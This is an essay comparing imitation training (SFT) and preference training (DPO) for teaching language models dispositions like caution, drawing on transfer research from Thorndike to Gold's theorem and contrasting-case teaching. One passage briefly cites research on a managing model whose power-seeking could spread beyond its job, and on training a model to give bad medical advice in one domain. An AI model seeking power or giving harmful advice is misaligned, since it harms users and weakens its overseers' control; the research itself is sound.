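# Do contrastive negative examples make learned dispositions generalize further than imitation?

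## The question, the two ways of training, and how transfer is measured

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Its developers then train it on a much smaller set of examples to make it an assistant with particular habits. In imitation training, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each example pairs a prompt with a good answer, and training makes the model more likely to give that answer. In pairwise training, each example contains a chosen and a rejected answer to the same prompt, and training makes the model favour the chosen one. The most common pairwise method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

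Developers often use such training to instil a disposition such as caution or honesty, meaning a stable tendency to choose in a certain way across situations. Training can cover only a small part of the situations the model will meet, so its value depends on whether the disposition carries over to the rest. One claim in the recent literature is that pairwise training carries a disposition to new types of task where imitation training does not. The usual explanation is that a rejected answer serves as a negative example, showing the model what not to do, and so provides information that good answers alone may lack.

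Some results fit the claim well. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) is a benchmark for advice in which a warm tone can crowd out what the user needs. On one family of trap questions, the open model OLMo-2 went wrong 52.3% of the time both before fine-tuning and after SFT, but only 13.8% after DPO. The two stages used different data, so the drop may owe as much to the data as to the pairwise method. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, found the opposite ranking. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to choose cautiously between gambles for small sums, then offered it gambles for astronomically large ones. It took the safe option about 2% of the time before training, about 70% after SFT and 52% after DPO.

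### The two loss functions

Both methods work by minimising a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from what the training examples call for. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Imitation training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

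where $y_w$ is the good answer, $\mathcal{D}$ is the training set, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that set and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The loss is zero when the model gives the good answer with certainty, and it grows without limit as that answer's probability approaches zero.

DPO works with the change in an answer's probability since the start of training. Call that change the shift:

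$$s_\theta(x, y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The shift is positive for an answer that has become more likely and negative for one that has become less likely. DPO compares the shifts of the two answers in each pair, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(s_\theta(x, y_w) - s_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

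Here $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and the average is over all pairs in the training set. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ is positive, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the new model closer to the reference model it started from.

The formula comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older procedure in which a separate model gives each answer a reward, $r(x,y)$. Training the language model maximizes this reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for drifting from the reference model. The best solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is hard to compute, but it cancels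 in the standard Bradley–Terry model of preferences, where a person's choice between two answers depends only on the difference between their rewards. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore train on pairs directly, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

An example shows how the two losses differ. A user writes, "The disk is almost full. Should I delete the old backups?" The chosen answer is "Check first that a newer copy works" and the rejected answer is "Yes, delete them all." The probabilities below are made up, and are far larger than a model would give whole answers in practice. All other possible answers share the remaining probability, and $\beta$ is 0.1.

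| State of the model | Cautious answer | Reckless answer | SFT loss | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10 | 0.30 | 2.303 | 0.693 |
| Outcome A | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.916 | 0.608 |
| Outcome B | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.916 | 0.509 |
| Outcome C | 0.05 | 0.005 | 2.996 | 0.537 |

In outcome B the model has almost stopped giving the reckless answer, while in outcome A it still gives it one time in five. The SFT loss is the same for both because the reckless answer doesn't appear in its formula. Imitation training does tend to make the reckless answer less likely, since probabilities sum to one and the cautious answer can only gain probability if other answers lose it, but the examples don't determine which ones. The DPO loss is different for A and B. In outcome C, it is well below its starting value even though the cautious answer has become half as likely, because the reckless answer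 has become sixty times less likely. This can happen because the loss depends only on the margin between the two answers, a problem Lambert warns about in *Lecture 6* of a course on this kind of training.

### What a rejected answer can rule out

The rejected answer matters most when the good answers share something besides the disposition. Suppose every cautious answer in the training set is also short. A model that learned "be cautious" and one that learned "be short" would fit the examples equally well, but they would answer differently on a prompt where the cautious answer is a long checklist and the reckless answer is "Yes." Caution is the deep feature here, the property that makes the answers right, and shortness is a surface feature that accompanies it.

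Rejected answers help only if they distinguish between the two rules. If each short, cautious answer is paired with a long, reckless one, both rules still fit. Training may even strengthen the wrong rule, because a stronger preference for short answers lowers the DPO loss. If the reckless answer is also short, "be short" no longer explains why the cautious answer is preferred. The two answers then form a minimal pair, meaning they differ only in the feature to be learned. Teachers use the same principle when they set contrasting cases side by side.

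A long cautious answer among the good ones would also rule out "be short", so imitation training can do this without a negative example. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) dealt with a similar problem this way in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. They wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character, some of which included worked gambles. Half of those gambles came out in favor of the safe option and half in favor of the risky one, because the examples might otherwise have taught a preference for certainty. The case for rejected answers is stronger where good answers are too varied to collect. According to the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), pairwise training helped most on tasks where a judge can tell better from worse but nobody can list all the right answers.

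### Near and far transfer

Psychologists have argued about the same problem in people for more than a century. Near transfer means applying what one has learned to a problem much like the original, and far transfer means applying it to a very different one. Kaminske's *Learner Perceived Similarity and Transfer* describes the two as parts of one continuum. Far transfer is valued more because the learner has to abstract a principle and recognise it without the familiar cues.

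The distance of transfer is hard to define. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, blamed the long dispute over transfer on researchers comparing different things under the same name. They set out nine dimensions for describing transfer. Three concern the content of what transfers: the kind of skill, the change in performance that counts as success, and how much the learner has to recall unaided. The other six concern the context and can be loosely adapted to language models.

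| Dimension of context | A far test of caution learned from questions about backups | Do AI evaluations vary it? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | Advice on medicines | Usually |
| Physical context | A live server in place of a simulated one | Seldom |
| Temporal context | The same questions after much further training | Seldom |
| Functional context | A risky choice buried in a larger piece of work | Sometimes |
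| Social context | A decision that several agents share | Seldom |
| Modality | A command to a tool in place of a written answer | Often |

Temporal context is the dimension of transfer that applies least well to models. A frozen model does not change as weeks pass, so the closest equivalent to a delay between training and testing is more training on other things.

Studies usually test transfer by changing the domain. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), for instance, trains models to summarize informal Reddit posts and tests them on news articles. Dhoot and colleagues went further by changing the task's format and function. They embedded the decision in a larger work product, had the model act through a tool call, replaced numerical probabilities with words such as "likely", and removed the list of options so that the model had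 to divide a budget freely.

Some of these steps are short by the standards of psychology. *Far transfer of retrieval-practice benefits*, a study of human learning, counts a change of test format as near transfer. Machine-learning researchers use the term distribution shift for any difference between the inputs a model trained on and those it meets later, and even an enormous shift can require only near transfer. The prizes in the test by Zhang and colleagues spanned 98 orders of magnitude, but the model still chose between gambles from a menu. Success on that test is little evidence of whether the same model would show caution in a medical conversation. Barnett and Ceci concluded that a single effect size for far transfer is misguided. An overall verdict on whether DPO or SFT "generalizes further" is misguided too, because one method could generalize better across domains but worse across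 formats.

These evaluations leave out one kind of transfer. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* (Schwartz, Bransford and Sears, 2005) distinguishes the direct application of old knowledge from preparation for future learning, which shows only when people get the chance to learn more. AI evaluations usually test direct application by giving a frozen model new prompts and scoring the replies, so they would miss a method whose benefit was to make the next round of training quicker.

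### Reaching further and stopping in the right place

More transfer is not always better. Schwartz and colleagues describe school principals who had to plan the recovery of bald eagles in their state. Some proposed bringing in adult eagles from elsewhere, as wildlife managers do with wolves and bears, but this would fail because eagles imprint on their territory. These principals had applied their knowledge to a case it did not fit, which psychologists call negative transfer.

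A disposition can overreach in the same way. Dhoot and colleagues wanted an agent that takes a sure \$40 over an even chance of \$100 or nothing, but also takes a 75% chance of \$600 over a sure \$5, since their formula for risk aversion values that gamble at about \$138. A model that always takes the sure thing gets the first choice right and the second wrong. If an evaluation contained only choices of the first kind, that model would appear to generalize very well. They therefore included items on which the right answer is to accept a favourable gamble. These items showed that one of their models, which had learned from a written description of the character instead of from pairs, was over-cautious on every close choice.

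Sometimes the right boundary depends on the role. *Selective Generalization*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the example of a model that manages workers. Modest power-seeking might help it in that job but be dangerous anywhere else.

Rejected answers can teach a model to avoid only the kinds of mistakes they contain. Rejecting reckless answers trains it to be more careful. To also discourage too much caution, the rejected answers have to include timid ones, such as turning down a plainly good bet. In the DPO recipe of Zhang and colleagues, as Dhoot and colleagues describe it, every rejected answer was the one with the highest expected payoff. Those pairs all push the model toward caution, so only the content of the chosen answers can limit how cautious it becomes.

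### What else differs between the two methods

Comparing SFT with DPO changes several things at once. One is the loss. SFT pushes the probability of the chosen answer toward 1, while DPO widens the margin between the chosen and rejected answers. The losses would differ in this way even if the rejected answers carried no useful information.

Unlike plain SFT, DPO also has an anchor, a reference model that limits how far the trained model moves. Such a limit can change how widely a behaviour spreads even when training uses no negative examples. According to *Selective Generalization*, a penalty for departing from the original model worked better than mixing in other training data when the aim was a model that gave bad medical advice but stayed well-behaved elsewhere. The anchor's strength, set by $\beta$, matters too. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) trained three open models at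 many values of $\beta$. Mistral-7B did well on tests of logic only in a narrow band around 0.01, while another model changed smoothly as $\beta$ varied. A comparison at a single $\beta$ may therefore measure DPO at its best or worst setting.

DPO and imitation training (SFT) often use answers from different sources. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, both answers in a pair are on-policy, written by the model in training or its starting copy. Answers for SFT often come from people or a stronger model. The *Index SLM Technical Report* describes trying both sources for refusals of unsafe requests and preferring the model's own refusals to a curated human collection. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) found that the gap in quality between chosen and rejected answers, which depends partly on which models wrote them, explained gains outside the training domain. If only DPO trains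 on the model's own answers, the source of the answers could explain the whole difference in generalization between the two methods.

The settings of the training run can also differ. DPO usually starts from a model that has already been through SFT, so "DPO" in a results table often means SFT followed by DPO. The amount of data can differ too. The recipes that Dhoot and colleagues adopted used 1,000 worked answers for SFT and 600 pairs for DPO. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, is hard to equalise because a rate that suits one loss may be too low for the other. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave both methods the same rate and two passes through the data. This removes one difference, but a careful comparison would also tune each method separately and compare the best runs.

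A fair test changes only the rejected answers and holds everything else fixed. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) comes close. Its SFT and DPO runs share the same model, good examples, number of examples and training settings, and DPO also uses the rejected ones. DPO gained most on a family of models absent from its training pairs. The runs still differ in one other way, because DPO was anchored to a reference model and SFT was not.

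*Objective Matters* (2026) includes methods that can separate those two factors. It compares six ways of training with the data, subject area, model design and optimization settings fixed. One adds a penalty for drift to imitation training, which supplies an anchor without negatives. Another, odds ratio preference optimization, learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers with no reference model to anchor it. If rejected answers make a disposition transfer to new tasks, odds ratio preference optimization should share DPO's advantage, and imitation with a drift penalty should not. A more direct test would use DPO throughout, change only the rejected answers from long and reckless to short and reckless, and then test for caution on tasks where a cautious answer must be long.

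## Early experiments and theory on negative examples, 1901 to 1975

The dispute over how far training carries over to other tasks began with two American psychologists, Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth. In 1901 they had people practise estimating the areas of rectangles, telling them the true area after each guess, and then tested them on other sizes and shapes. People improved less on unfamiliar shapes than on shapes like the training rectangles, and some did not improve at all. Their skill was uneven even within the trained range. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres on areas of 41 but only 3.1 on areas of 42. Each figure comes from about ten judgments, but such jumps occurred more often than chance would produce. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task improves another only where the two share identical elements, as when multiplication uses addition.

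In Thorndike and Woodworth's theory, the elements shared by two tasks could be ideas as well as habits. One of their participants noticed a tendency to guess too low and corrected for it on every shape. Charles Judd built a rival account on cases like this. In an experiment he reported in 1908, boys threw darts at a target under twelve inches of water, where refraction made it appear in the wrong place. Half of them had heard an explanation of refraction. Both groups did about equally well until the water dropped to four inches. The boys who knew the theory then adjusted quickly, while the others kept making large errors. Judd concluded that a principle transfers to new conditions when a practised habit does not.

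Judd published no scores, and a later version of the experiment supports only part of his conclusion. In 1941 Hendrickson and Schroeder had 90 boys fire an air gun at a target under six inches of water and then under two inches. Boys given no explanation needed an average of 9.1 shots to master the first depth and 6.0 to master the second. Boys given the fullest explanation needed 7.7 and 4.6. The explanation gave them a lead of about 1.4 shots at the first depth, and the lead was the same at the second.

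Both accounts leave open what a learner takes from the training. A boy who practises at one depth could learn "aim a hand's breadth below the target" or "aim lower when the water is deeper", because both rules fit his practice at that depth. Animal experiments showed how a negative example can determine which rule a learner acquires.

### Discrimination training and peak shift

In discrimination training, an experimenter rewards a response to one stimulus and withholds the reward for another. Jenkins and Harrison (1960) compared this with training on the rewarded stimulus alone, using pigeons that pecked a key for food. Some birds heard a 1,000-hertz tone throughout training. For the others, the tone alternated with silence, and pecking produced food only during the tone. The experimenters then played tones from 300 to 3,500 hertz and counted the pecks.

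The birds that had always heard the tone pecked at much the same rate whatever its pitch. The birds that had learned to tell it from silence pecked most at 1,000 hertz and less as the pitch moved away from that in either direction. When Jenkins and Harrison used a 950-hertz tone as the negative stimulus in 1962, the birds responded to a much narrower range of pitches still.

The tone had accompanied every reward in the first group, yet its pitch had almost no effect on the birds' behavior. Similarly, when all the good answers in a training set share some property, the learner has no reason to treat that property as important. The tone did affect behavior in birds trained with a negative stimulus that lacked it, and small differences in pitch affected behavior in birds whose negative stimulus differed slightly in pitch.

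The result also complicates the claim that negative examples make learning generalize further. The pigeons trained without a negative stimulus responded to the widest range of pitches. Discrimination training narrowed that range and tied the response to a particular feature. For a disposition such as caution, that helps only if the feature is the underlying reason for caution rather than a surface cue.

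Sharper control can come with an overshoot. Kenneth Spence had given a theory in 1937 from which it follows. Reward builds up a tendency to respond, called excitation, which is strongest at the rewarded stimulus and spreads to similar ones. Failure to reward builds up inhibition, which spreads in the same way around the negative stimulus. The strength of the response to a stimulus $x$ is the difference between them:

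$$N(x) = E(x) - I(x)$$

The numbers below are made up to show the effect for colours of light, with 550 nanometres rewarded and 560 unrewarded.

| Wavelength (nm) | Excitation | Inhibition | Net strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 32 | 8 | 24 |
| 530 | 61 | 20 | 41 |
| 540 | 88 | 36 | 52 |
| 550 (rewarded) | 100 | 53 | 47 |
| 560 (unrewarded) | 88 | 60 | 28 |
| 570 | 61 | 53 | 8 |

The strongest response falls at 540, a colour that never appeared in training. The excitation curve peaks at the rewarded colour, so its slope there is zero, but the inhibition curve is still rising toward the negative colour. The slope of the net curve at the rewarded colour is therefore $N'(550) = -I'(550) < 0$, so the net curve's peak must be further from the negative colour than 550 is.

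Spence devised the theory to explain transposition. An animal that has learned to choose the larger of two squares will often choose an even larger square over the one that was rewarded. Some psychologists took this as proof that the animal had learned the relation "larger". In Spence's account, the animal doesn't need to learn that relation, just as an animal with the strengths in the table would prefer 540 to 550 without learning one. According to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *Kenneth Wartinbee Spence* (2024), this derivation is part of Spence's main contribution to psychology.

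The two explanations predict the same choices near the training pair but different choices far from it. An animal that had learned "choose the shorter wavelength" would choose 520 over 530. An animal with the strengths in the table would choose 530, because both colours lie beyond the peak. A test near the training examples therefore can't show whether the learner has a rule.

Hanson (1959) found the predicted peak shift in pigeons. Livesey and McLaren (2009) define peak shift as a preference for values slightly beyond the rewarded one, on the side away from the unrewarded one. Hanson rewarded pecking at 550-nanometre light and gave different groups of birds different negative wavelengths, all longer than 550. Birds trained with the closest negatives responded most at about 540, and the shift was smaller when the negative was further from 550. Stevenson (1966) trained 24 pigeons with a negative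 stimulus at 574, and some responded most at 538 and 544.

Spence's subtraction does not fully explain these experiments. Hanson's birds pecked faster at the shifted peak than birds trained on 550 alone pecked at 550. Subtracting inhibition can only lower a response, so some other process must have raised it. According to an abstract reprinted by the Behaviorist Book Club, the wider series of pigeon studies found transposition and peak shift as predicted, but did not support other hypotheses from the theories of Spence and his ally Clark Hull.

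In Livesey and McLaren's experiments, people first generalized by physical similarity, then, as they learned more from the test, switched to a rule they could put into words. Someone who follows such a rule has no reason to respond less to extreme cases than to moderate ones.

If peak shift applied to a disposition such as caution, a learner whose rejected answers were slightly more reckless than the chosen ones would prefer answers more cautious than any chosen answer it had seen. DPO allows this general kind of overshoot because its loss keeps falling as the margin between the chosen and rejected answers widens.

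### Why people learn less easily from negative instances

In the 1950s psychologists asked how well people use negative instances to work out a concept. Earlier comparisons had favored positive instances, because one positive instance usually carries more information than one negative instance. Hovland and Weiss (1953) corrected for this by giving people either all-positive or all-negative sets, each sufficient to determine the concept. More people found the concept from the positive sets, and mixed sets gave results in between. Some people succeeded with negative instances alone, so the information was usable but harder to use.

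In *A Study of Thinking* (1956), Bruner, Goodnow and Austin attributed much of the difficulty of learning from negative instances to the indirect reasoning they require. They used 81 cards that varied in the shape, colour and number of figures and in the number of borders, with three possible values for each attribute. A concept was a combination of required values, such as "red circles".

A positive first card rules out far more concepts than a negative one. A concept can require one of three values on each of the four attributes or leave that attribute free, which gives $4^4 = 256$ concepts, including the trivial one that includes every card. Suppose the first card shows three red circles with two borders. If it is a positive instance, the concept must either require the value shown on each attribute or leave that attribute free, so only $2^4 = 16$ concepts remain. If it is a negative instance,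 it rules out those 16 and leaves 240, which are too many for anyone to track. A positive instance also gives the learner something to look at and keep in mind.

A negative instance is far more useful when there is a positive one to compare it with. After the positive card above, a negative card that differs from it in $k$ attributes rules out $2^{4-k}$ of the 16 remaining concepts.

| Attributes in which the negative card differs | Concepts ruled out | Concepts left |
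|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 2 | 14 |
| 4 | 1 | 15 |

If a negative card differs from a red positive card only in colour, the learner knows that the concept requires red. If it differs in all four attributes, the learner knows only that at least one of them matters. Bruner and colleagues described a strategy called conservative focusing, in which a person keeps one positive card as the focus and changes one attribute at a time. Four such tests always identify the concept.

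The arithmetic applies loosely to pairs of answers from a language model. Two answers written separately usually differ in length, tone, detail and content, so the rejected one resembles a card with several changes. The model then needs many pairs in which the accidental differences vary to learn which difference matters.

Negative feedback differs from a negative instance because it corrects something the learner has just done, whereas a negative instance may exclude a possibility the learner never considered. In *The relative effectiveness of positive and negative information feedback* (1970), college students solved a concept task while hearing only "right" after correct responses or only "wrong" after incorrect ones. Those who heard "wrong" did significantly better, even with the frequency of feedback controlled. An on-policy rejected answer is closer to negative feedback than to a negative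 instance, because the model being trained produced it.

### Gold's theorem

Negative instances can be necessary even though people have trouble with them. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that for some families of rules, no learner can succeed on positive examples alone, however long it has. Gold was studying how a child might learn a language without anyone pointing out which sentences are ungrammatical. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) gives a simplified proof and corrects several popular misreadings.

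In the theorem, a language is any set of strings of symbols. A text for a language is an endless sequence of its strings, in any order and with any repeats, in which each string appears at least once. A learner is any function that takes the strings seen so far and returns a guess at the language. The learner identifies a language in the limit if, on every text for that language, it eventually reaches the right guess and never changes it. It identifies a class of languages if it does this for every language in the class.

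Gold showed that no learner can identify a class that contains every finite language and at least one infinite one. To see why, let whole numbers stand for strings, and let the infinite language contain all of them from 1 upward. A teacher can then make any learner fail as follows.

1. The teacher repeats the number 1. An endless run of 1s is a text for the language {1}, so a successful learner must at some point guess {1}.
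2. The teacher then repeats the number 2. The sequence would now be a text for {1, 2}, so the learner must at some point switch to {1, 2}.
3. The teacher goes on to 3, then 4, and so on, waiting each time for the learner to switch to the new, larger language.

If at some stage the learner never makes the switch, the teacher repeats the same number forever, and the learner fails on a finite language. If the learner always switches, the sequence contains every whole number and is a text for the infinite language, but the learner changes its guess infinitely often and never settles on that language. The same argument works for any infinite language, since a teacher can number its strings.

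The difficulty is that positive examples can contradict a guess that is too narrow but never one that is too broad, because they all fit the broader guess. The learner therefore can never safely guess the infinite language, since the examples it has seen so far also fit a finite one.

Labelled negatives remove the obstacle. Gold called a source of labelled examples an informant. If every whole number eventually appears, marked as inside or outside the language, a simple learner succeeds. It guesses "all whole numbers" until some number is labelled "outside", and from then on guesses exactly the set of numbers labelled "inside" so far. If the language is the infinite one, all whole numbers, the learner is right from the start. If the language is finite, a number outside it must eventually appear, and so must all of its members, after which the learner's guess is correct and stays correct.

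The same idea extends to much larger classes. The learner lists the candidate languages and always guesses the first one that agrees with the data. Each wrong candidate listed before the right one differs from it on some string, and the learner eventually sees that string's label and rules the candidate out. Johnson explains that a learner with an informant can identify the primitive recursive languages, a very large class. With text, apart from one technical special case, a learner cannot identify even the regular languages, which have some of the simplest grammars.

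Dana Angluin later found exactly when positive examples are enough. Each language in the class must have a finite set of telltale strings, and no narrower language in the class may contain all of them. Once those strings have appeared, the learner can guess that language without the risk that a narrower one is correct. For a disposition, this means good answers can be enough if some of them, taken together, fit the intended rule but no narrower rule the learner might adopt.

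### What the theorem does not show

The theorem is about classes of languages, not the complexity of any one language. A single language is trivial to identify, because a learner can always give that language as its answer. Johnson adds that even an infinite class is easy if no two of its languages share a string, because the learner can tell from the first example which language is correct.

Johnson points out that the proof covers every possible learner, including one that prefers simple rules or treats the long absence of some kind of sentence as a sign that the language excludes it. The common reply that real learners have such biases therefore fails as it stands. Learning becomes possible only if the problem changes. A prior, meaning a set of assumptions held before seeing any data, can change the problem by excluding some languages altogether, so that the remaining class meets Angluin's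 condition.

The teacher in Gold's proof watches the learner and chooses examples to mislead it. If a fixed random process generates the examples instead, a rule that is too broad predicts examples that never appear, and their absence is evidence against it. James Horning showed in 1969 that a learner can use this evidence to identify certain probabilistic grammars from positive examples, and later probabilistic work treats counterexamples the same way.

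Johnson himself objects that Gold's standard of success is too strict, because the learner must succeed on every possible text, including ones no child would ever hear, and too loose, because the learner may take any amount of time. A child gets a language roughly right within a few years, after hearing about 4.3 million sentences by one estimate. If Gold's definition included a fixed deadline, a learner would fail even on some classes of two languages, because a teacher could show only strings that both languages contain until the deadline passed. Johnson concludes that the theorem cannot establish that children need negative data.

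Computer scientists eventually adopted a different standard, the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) model, which Leslie Valiant introduced in the 1980s. Shafer (2021), in *Language Identification in the Limit*, explains how the limitations of Gold's definition help to motivate this model. A PAC learner need only be nearly right, with high probability, after a limited number of examples. The usual guarantee covers new cases from the same source as the training examples, but does not extend to distribution shift.

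Imitation training of a language model is closer to the statistical case than to Gold's, because making each good answer more probable makes other answers less probable, even though no one has labelled them as bad. Good answers can also contradict a rule such as "always play safe", as the balanced gambles of Dhoot and colleagues were meant to do. Gold's theorem is therefore no reason to think that imitation training cannot teach a disposition. It does show that positive examples alone can leave a rule that is too broad uncorrected.

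### Winston's arch program

Gold's informant eventually labels every string, in no particular order. Patrick Winston showed that a learner can gain much from a few well-chosen negative examples. His 1970 MIT thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, describes a program that learned concepts such as "arch" from scenes made of toy blocks. The program represented each scene as a network of objects and relations, such as one block standing upright, another lying on top, or two blocks not touching. It compared each new scene with its current description of the concept and used the difference to revise that description.

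A near miss is a scene that fails to be an arch for one reason only. The lesson on arches runs roughly like this.

| Scene | Label | Difference from the current description | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate upright blocks support a third | Arch | None yet | Adopt this scene as the first description |
| The third block lies on the ground | Near miss | The uprights no longer support it | The uprights must support the top block |
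| The uprights stand side by side, touching | Near miss | There is no gap between them | The uprights must not touch |
| A wedge replaces the top block | Arch | The top has another shape | The top may be any object of a broader type |

The first scene contains the support and the gap, but the program cannot determine from it whether they are essential. The first near miss makes the support a requirement, and the next does the same for the gap. The wedge instead removes a restriction. The program needs both kinds of example because positive examples loosen the description and near misses tighten it.

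A later version of the program at the University of Edinburgh makes this division explicit by keeping two descriptions. The lower bound starts as a full description of the first arch, and the upper bound starts empty, so anything satisfies it. The conditions between the bounds are those the examples have not yet settled. The program requests arches and near misses until the two descriptions coincide.

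A near miss is so informative because it differs from a true arch in only one way. If the top block were on the ground and the uprights were also touching, the program could detect that something was wrong but not which change was responsible, the same loss of information as with the cards.

The method depends heavily on the teacher. Murdock (1997), summarizing Winston's 1975 chapter *Learning Structural Descriptions from Examples*, gives its main lesson as the power of "a carefully selected set of positive and negative examples". To select them, the teacher has to know the concept and anticipate what the learner has wrongly treated as optional. Winston also gave the program relations such as "supports" and "touches" in advance, so that a single difference between two scenes showed up as a single difference between their descriptions. If the program had compared the scenes point by point,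 moving one block would have changed many points, and the near miss would have lost the advantage of differing in only one way.

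## Contrasting cases and wrong models in teaching, 1989 to 2019

Winston's program started with the right vocabulary, including relations such as "supports" and "touches". Students new to a subject usually lack such a vocabulary, so they may see no difference between two examples that differ in an important way.

From the late 1980s, educational psychologists tested whether people can learn what to look for by carefully comparing examples. In most of their experiments, the examples differ but none is wrong. This research is useful here because a rejected answer is both different from the chosen answer and worse, and either property could be what helps.

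### Contrast as a way of noticing

The idea of contrasting cases goes back to James and Eleanor Gibson, who argued in 1955 that perceptual learning consists largely of telling apart things that used to look the same. Someone who sees a single pair of scissors may notice only that they are scissors. If a barber's pair lies next to a dressmaker's, the sharp points of one and the oversized finger hole of the other stand out, and the viewer can ask what each feature is for. In 1989 John Bransford and colleagues applied this idea to teaching, proposing that students should encounter the problem a piece of knowledge solves before a teacher explains that knowledge.

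*A Time for Telling* (Schwartz and Bransford, 1998) describes an early experiment by Dibble in which adults learned the names of letters in an unfamiliar alphabet. Beforehand, some spent 12 minutes copying the letters one after another, others spent 10 minutes comparing each letter with every other, and the rest had no preparation. Those who had copied the letters took as long to learn the names as those with no preparation, while those who had compared them learned significantly faster.

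Copying resembles imitation training because the learner reproduces each good example on its own and has no reason to attend to how it differs from the others. Comparing made people quicker to learn something new about the same letters, but Dibble's result is no evidence about letters they had not seen.

### Analysis first, explanation afterwards

Schwartz and Bransford tried the same approach with ideas. They gave students simplified data from classic memory experiments. One example listed what six people wrote when asked what happens on a visit to the doctor. Almost everyone mentioned checking in with the receptionist, but only one person mentioned following the nurse. By comparing the lists, a student can discover that people best recall the typical parts of a familiar event.

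In the first experiment, 21 undergraduates analysed raw data for four concepts and read a summary of the results for another four. Then they all heard a lecture on all eight. A week later they answered true-or-false questions about the concepts and got 93% right, whether or not they had analysed the data. They also predicted the results of a new experiment, in which people read a vague passage about washing clothes with or without its title. In their predictions, however, they mostly used the concepts whose data they had analysed.

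In the second experiment, graduate students either analysed data and then read a chapter, or read a chapter and summarized it. Students estimated that the two tasks took about the same time, and they noted about as many of the key ideas in each. They still had a 44% chance of using an idea in their predictions when they had overlooked the relevant pattern in the data, compared with 26% when they had written the idea into a summary. Analysing some contrasts seems to have prepared students to understand others when the chapter described them.

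For the third experiment, Schwartz and Bransford moved the work into class, where they could control the time, and divided 36 college sophomores into three groups.

| First session, 80 minutes | Second session, 30 minutes | Share of possible predictions made |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse the data | Hear a lecture | 43.8% |
| Analyse the data | Analyse the data further | 16.7% |
| Summarize a chapter | Hear a lecture | 14.6% |

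Contrast and explanation each did little without the other. Students who only analysed the data did poorly even on the patterns they had found, because they had no explanation of why those patterns mattered. Similarly, a preference pair shows a language model which answer is better but not why, so any explanation has to come from what the model has already learned.

These comparisons changed several things at once. The students who analysed data had a different task and different materials from those who summarized a chapter. Schwartz and Martin (2004), using a similar design, found that students who invented a formula for the spread of a set of numbers later learned more from a worked example than students who had first learned and practised a standard method. The psychologist John Sweller objected that in such studies nobody can tell which difference produced the effect.

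### The same cases under two kinds of instruction

In 2011 Schwartz, Chase and colleagues answered part of this objection in *Practicing Versus Inventing With Contrasting Cases* by giving all students the same cases. They taught density and speed to 128 eighth graders. The first worksheet showed three companies that transport clowns by bus. Each company had two buses of different sizes and packed the same number of clowns into every compartment of both. Two of the buses on the worksheet held equal numbers of clowns but differed in size, so a student who compared them could see that the number of clowns alone does not determine how crowded a bus is.

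Half the students read the formula for density and a worked example, then applied the formula to the worksheet. The others had to invent an index of crowdedness that would work for every company. They heard the formulas only after four such exercises.

| Measure | Told first | Invented first |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio structure redrawn from memory the next day | 52.3% | 75.5% |
| Surface details redrawn from memory | 31.3% | 27.1% |
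| Word problems on density and speed | 75.2% | 70.1% |
| Ratio used to describe pressure on a plate | 13.8% | 35.2% |
| Ratio used to describe the stiffness of trampolines, three weeks later | 23.0% | 53.5% |

The small differences on surface details and word problems could be due to chance. The two groups therefore did about equally well on the test closest to the lessons, but the inventors did much better on physics topics that neither group had studied. The gap on the trampoline problem was 0.66 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores spread). When the students took the pressure test, the inventors had not yet seen any formula, whereas the other students had already heard a lecture on why ratios matter in physics.

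Knowing the formula did not ensure that students noticed the structure. Nearly a fifth of the students who had read the formula first added it when they redrew the worksheet, though the original did not include it. They reproduced the ratios about as well as classmates who left it out.

In a second experiment, with 120 students, video showed that pairs of inventors shifted their attention from one company to another 20.1 times on average, compared with 6.0 times for pairs who had the formula. A typical pair with the formula counted the clowns and the compartments, divided, and moved on. Students with the formula got more of the worksheet answers right (91.8% against 84.7%), but only 23.3% of them used ratios on the trampoline problem, compared with 50.9% of the inventors.

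The inventors might only have picked up a habit of comparing cases, which would help on a test that also showed several. To check, Schwartz and colleagues gave half the students a problem with one trampoline instead of four. The inventors kept their advantage, so they had probably learned something about ratios.

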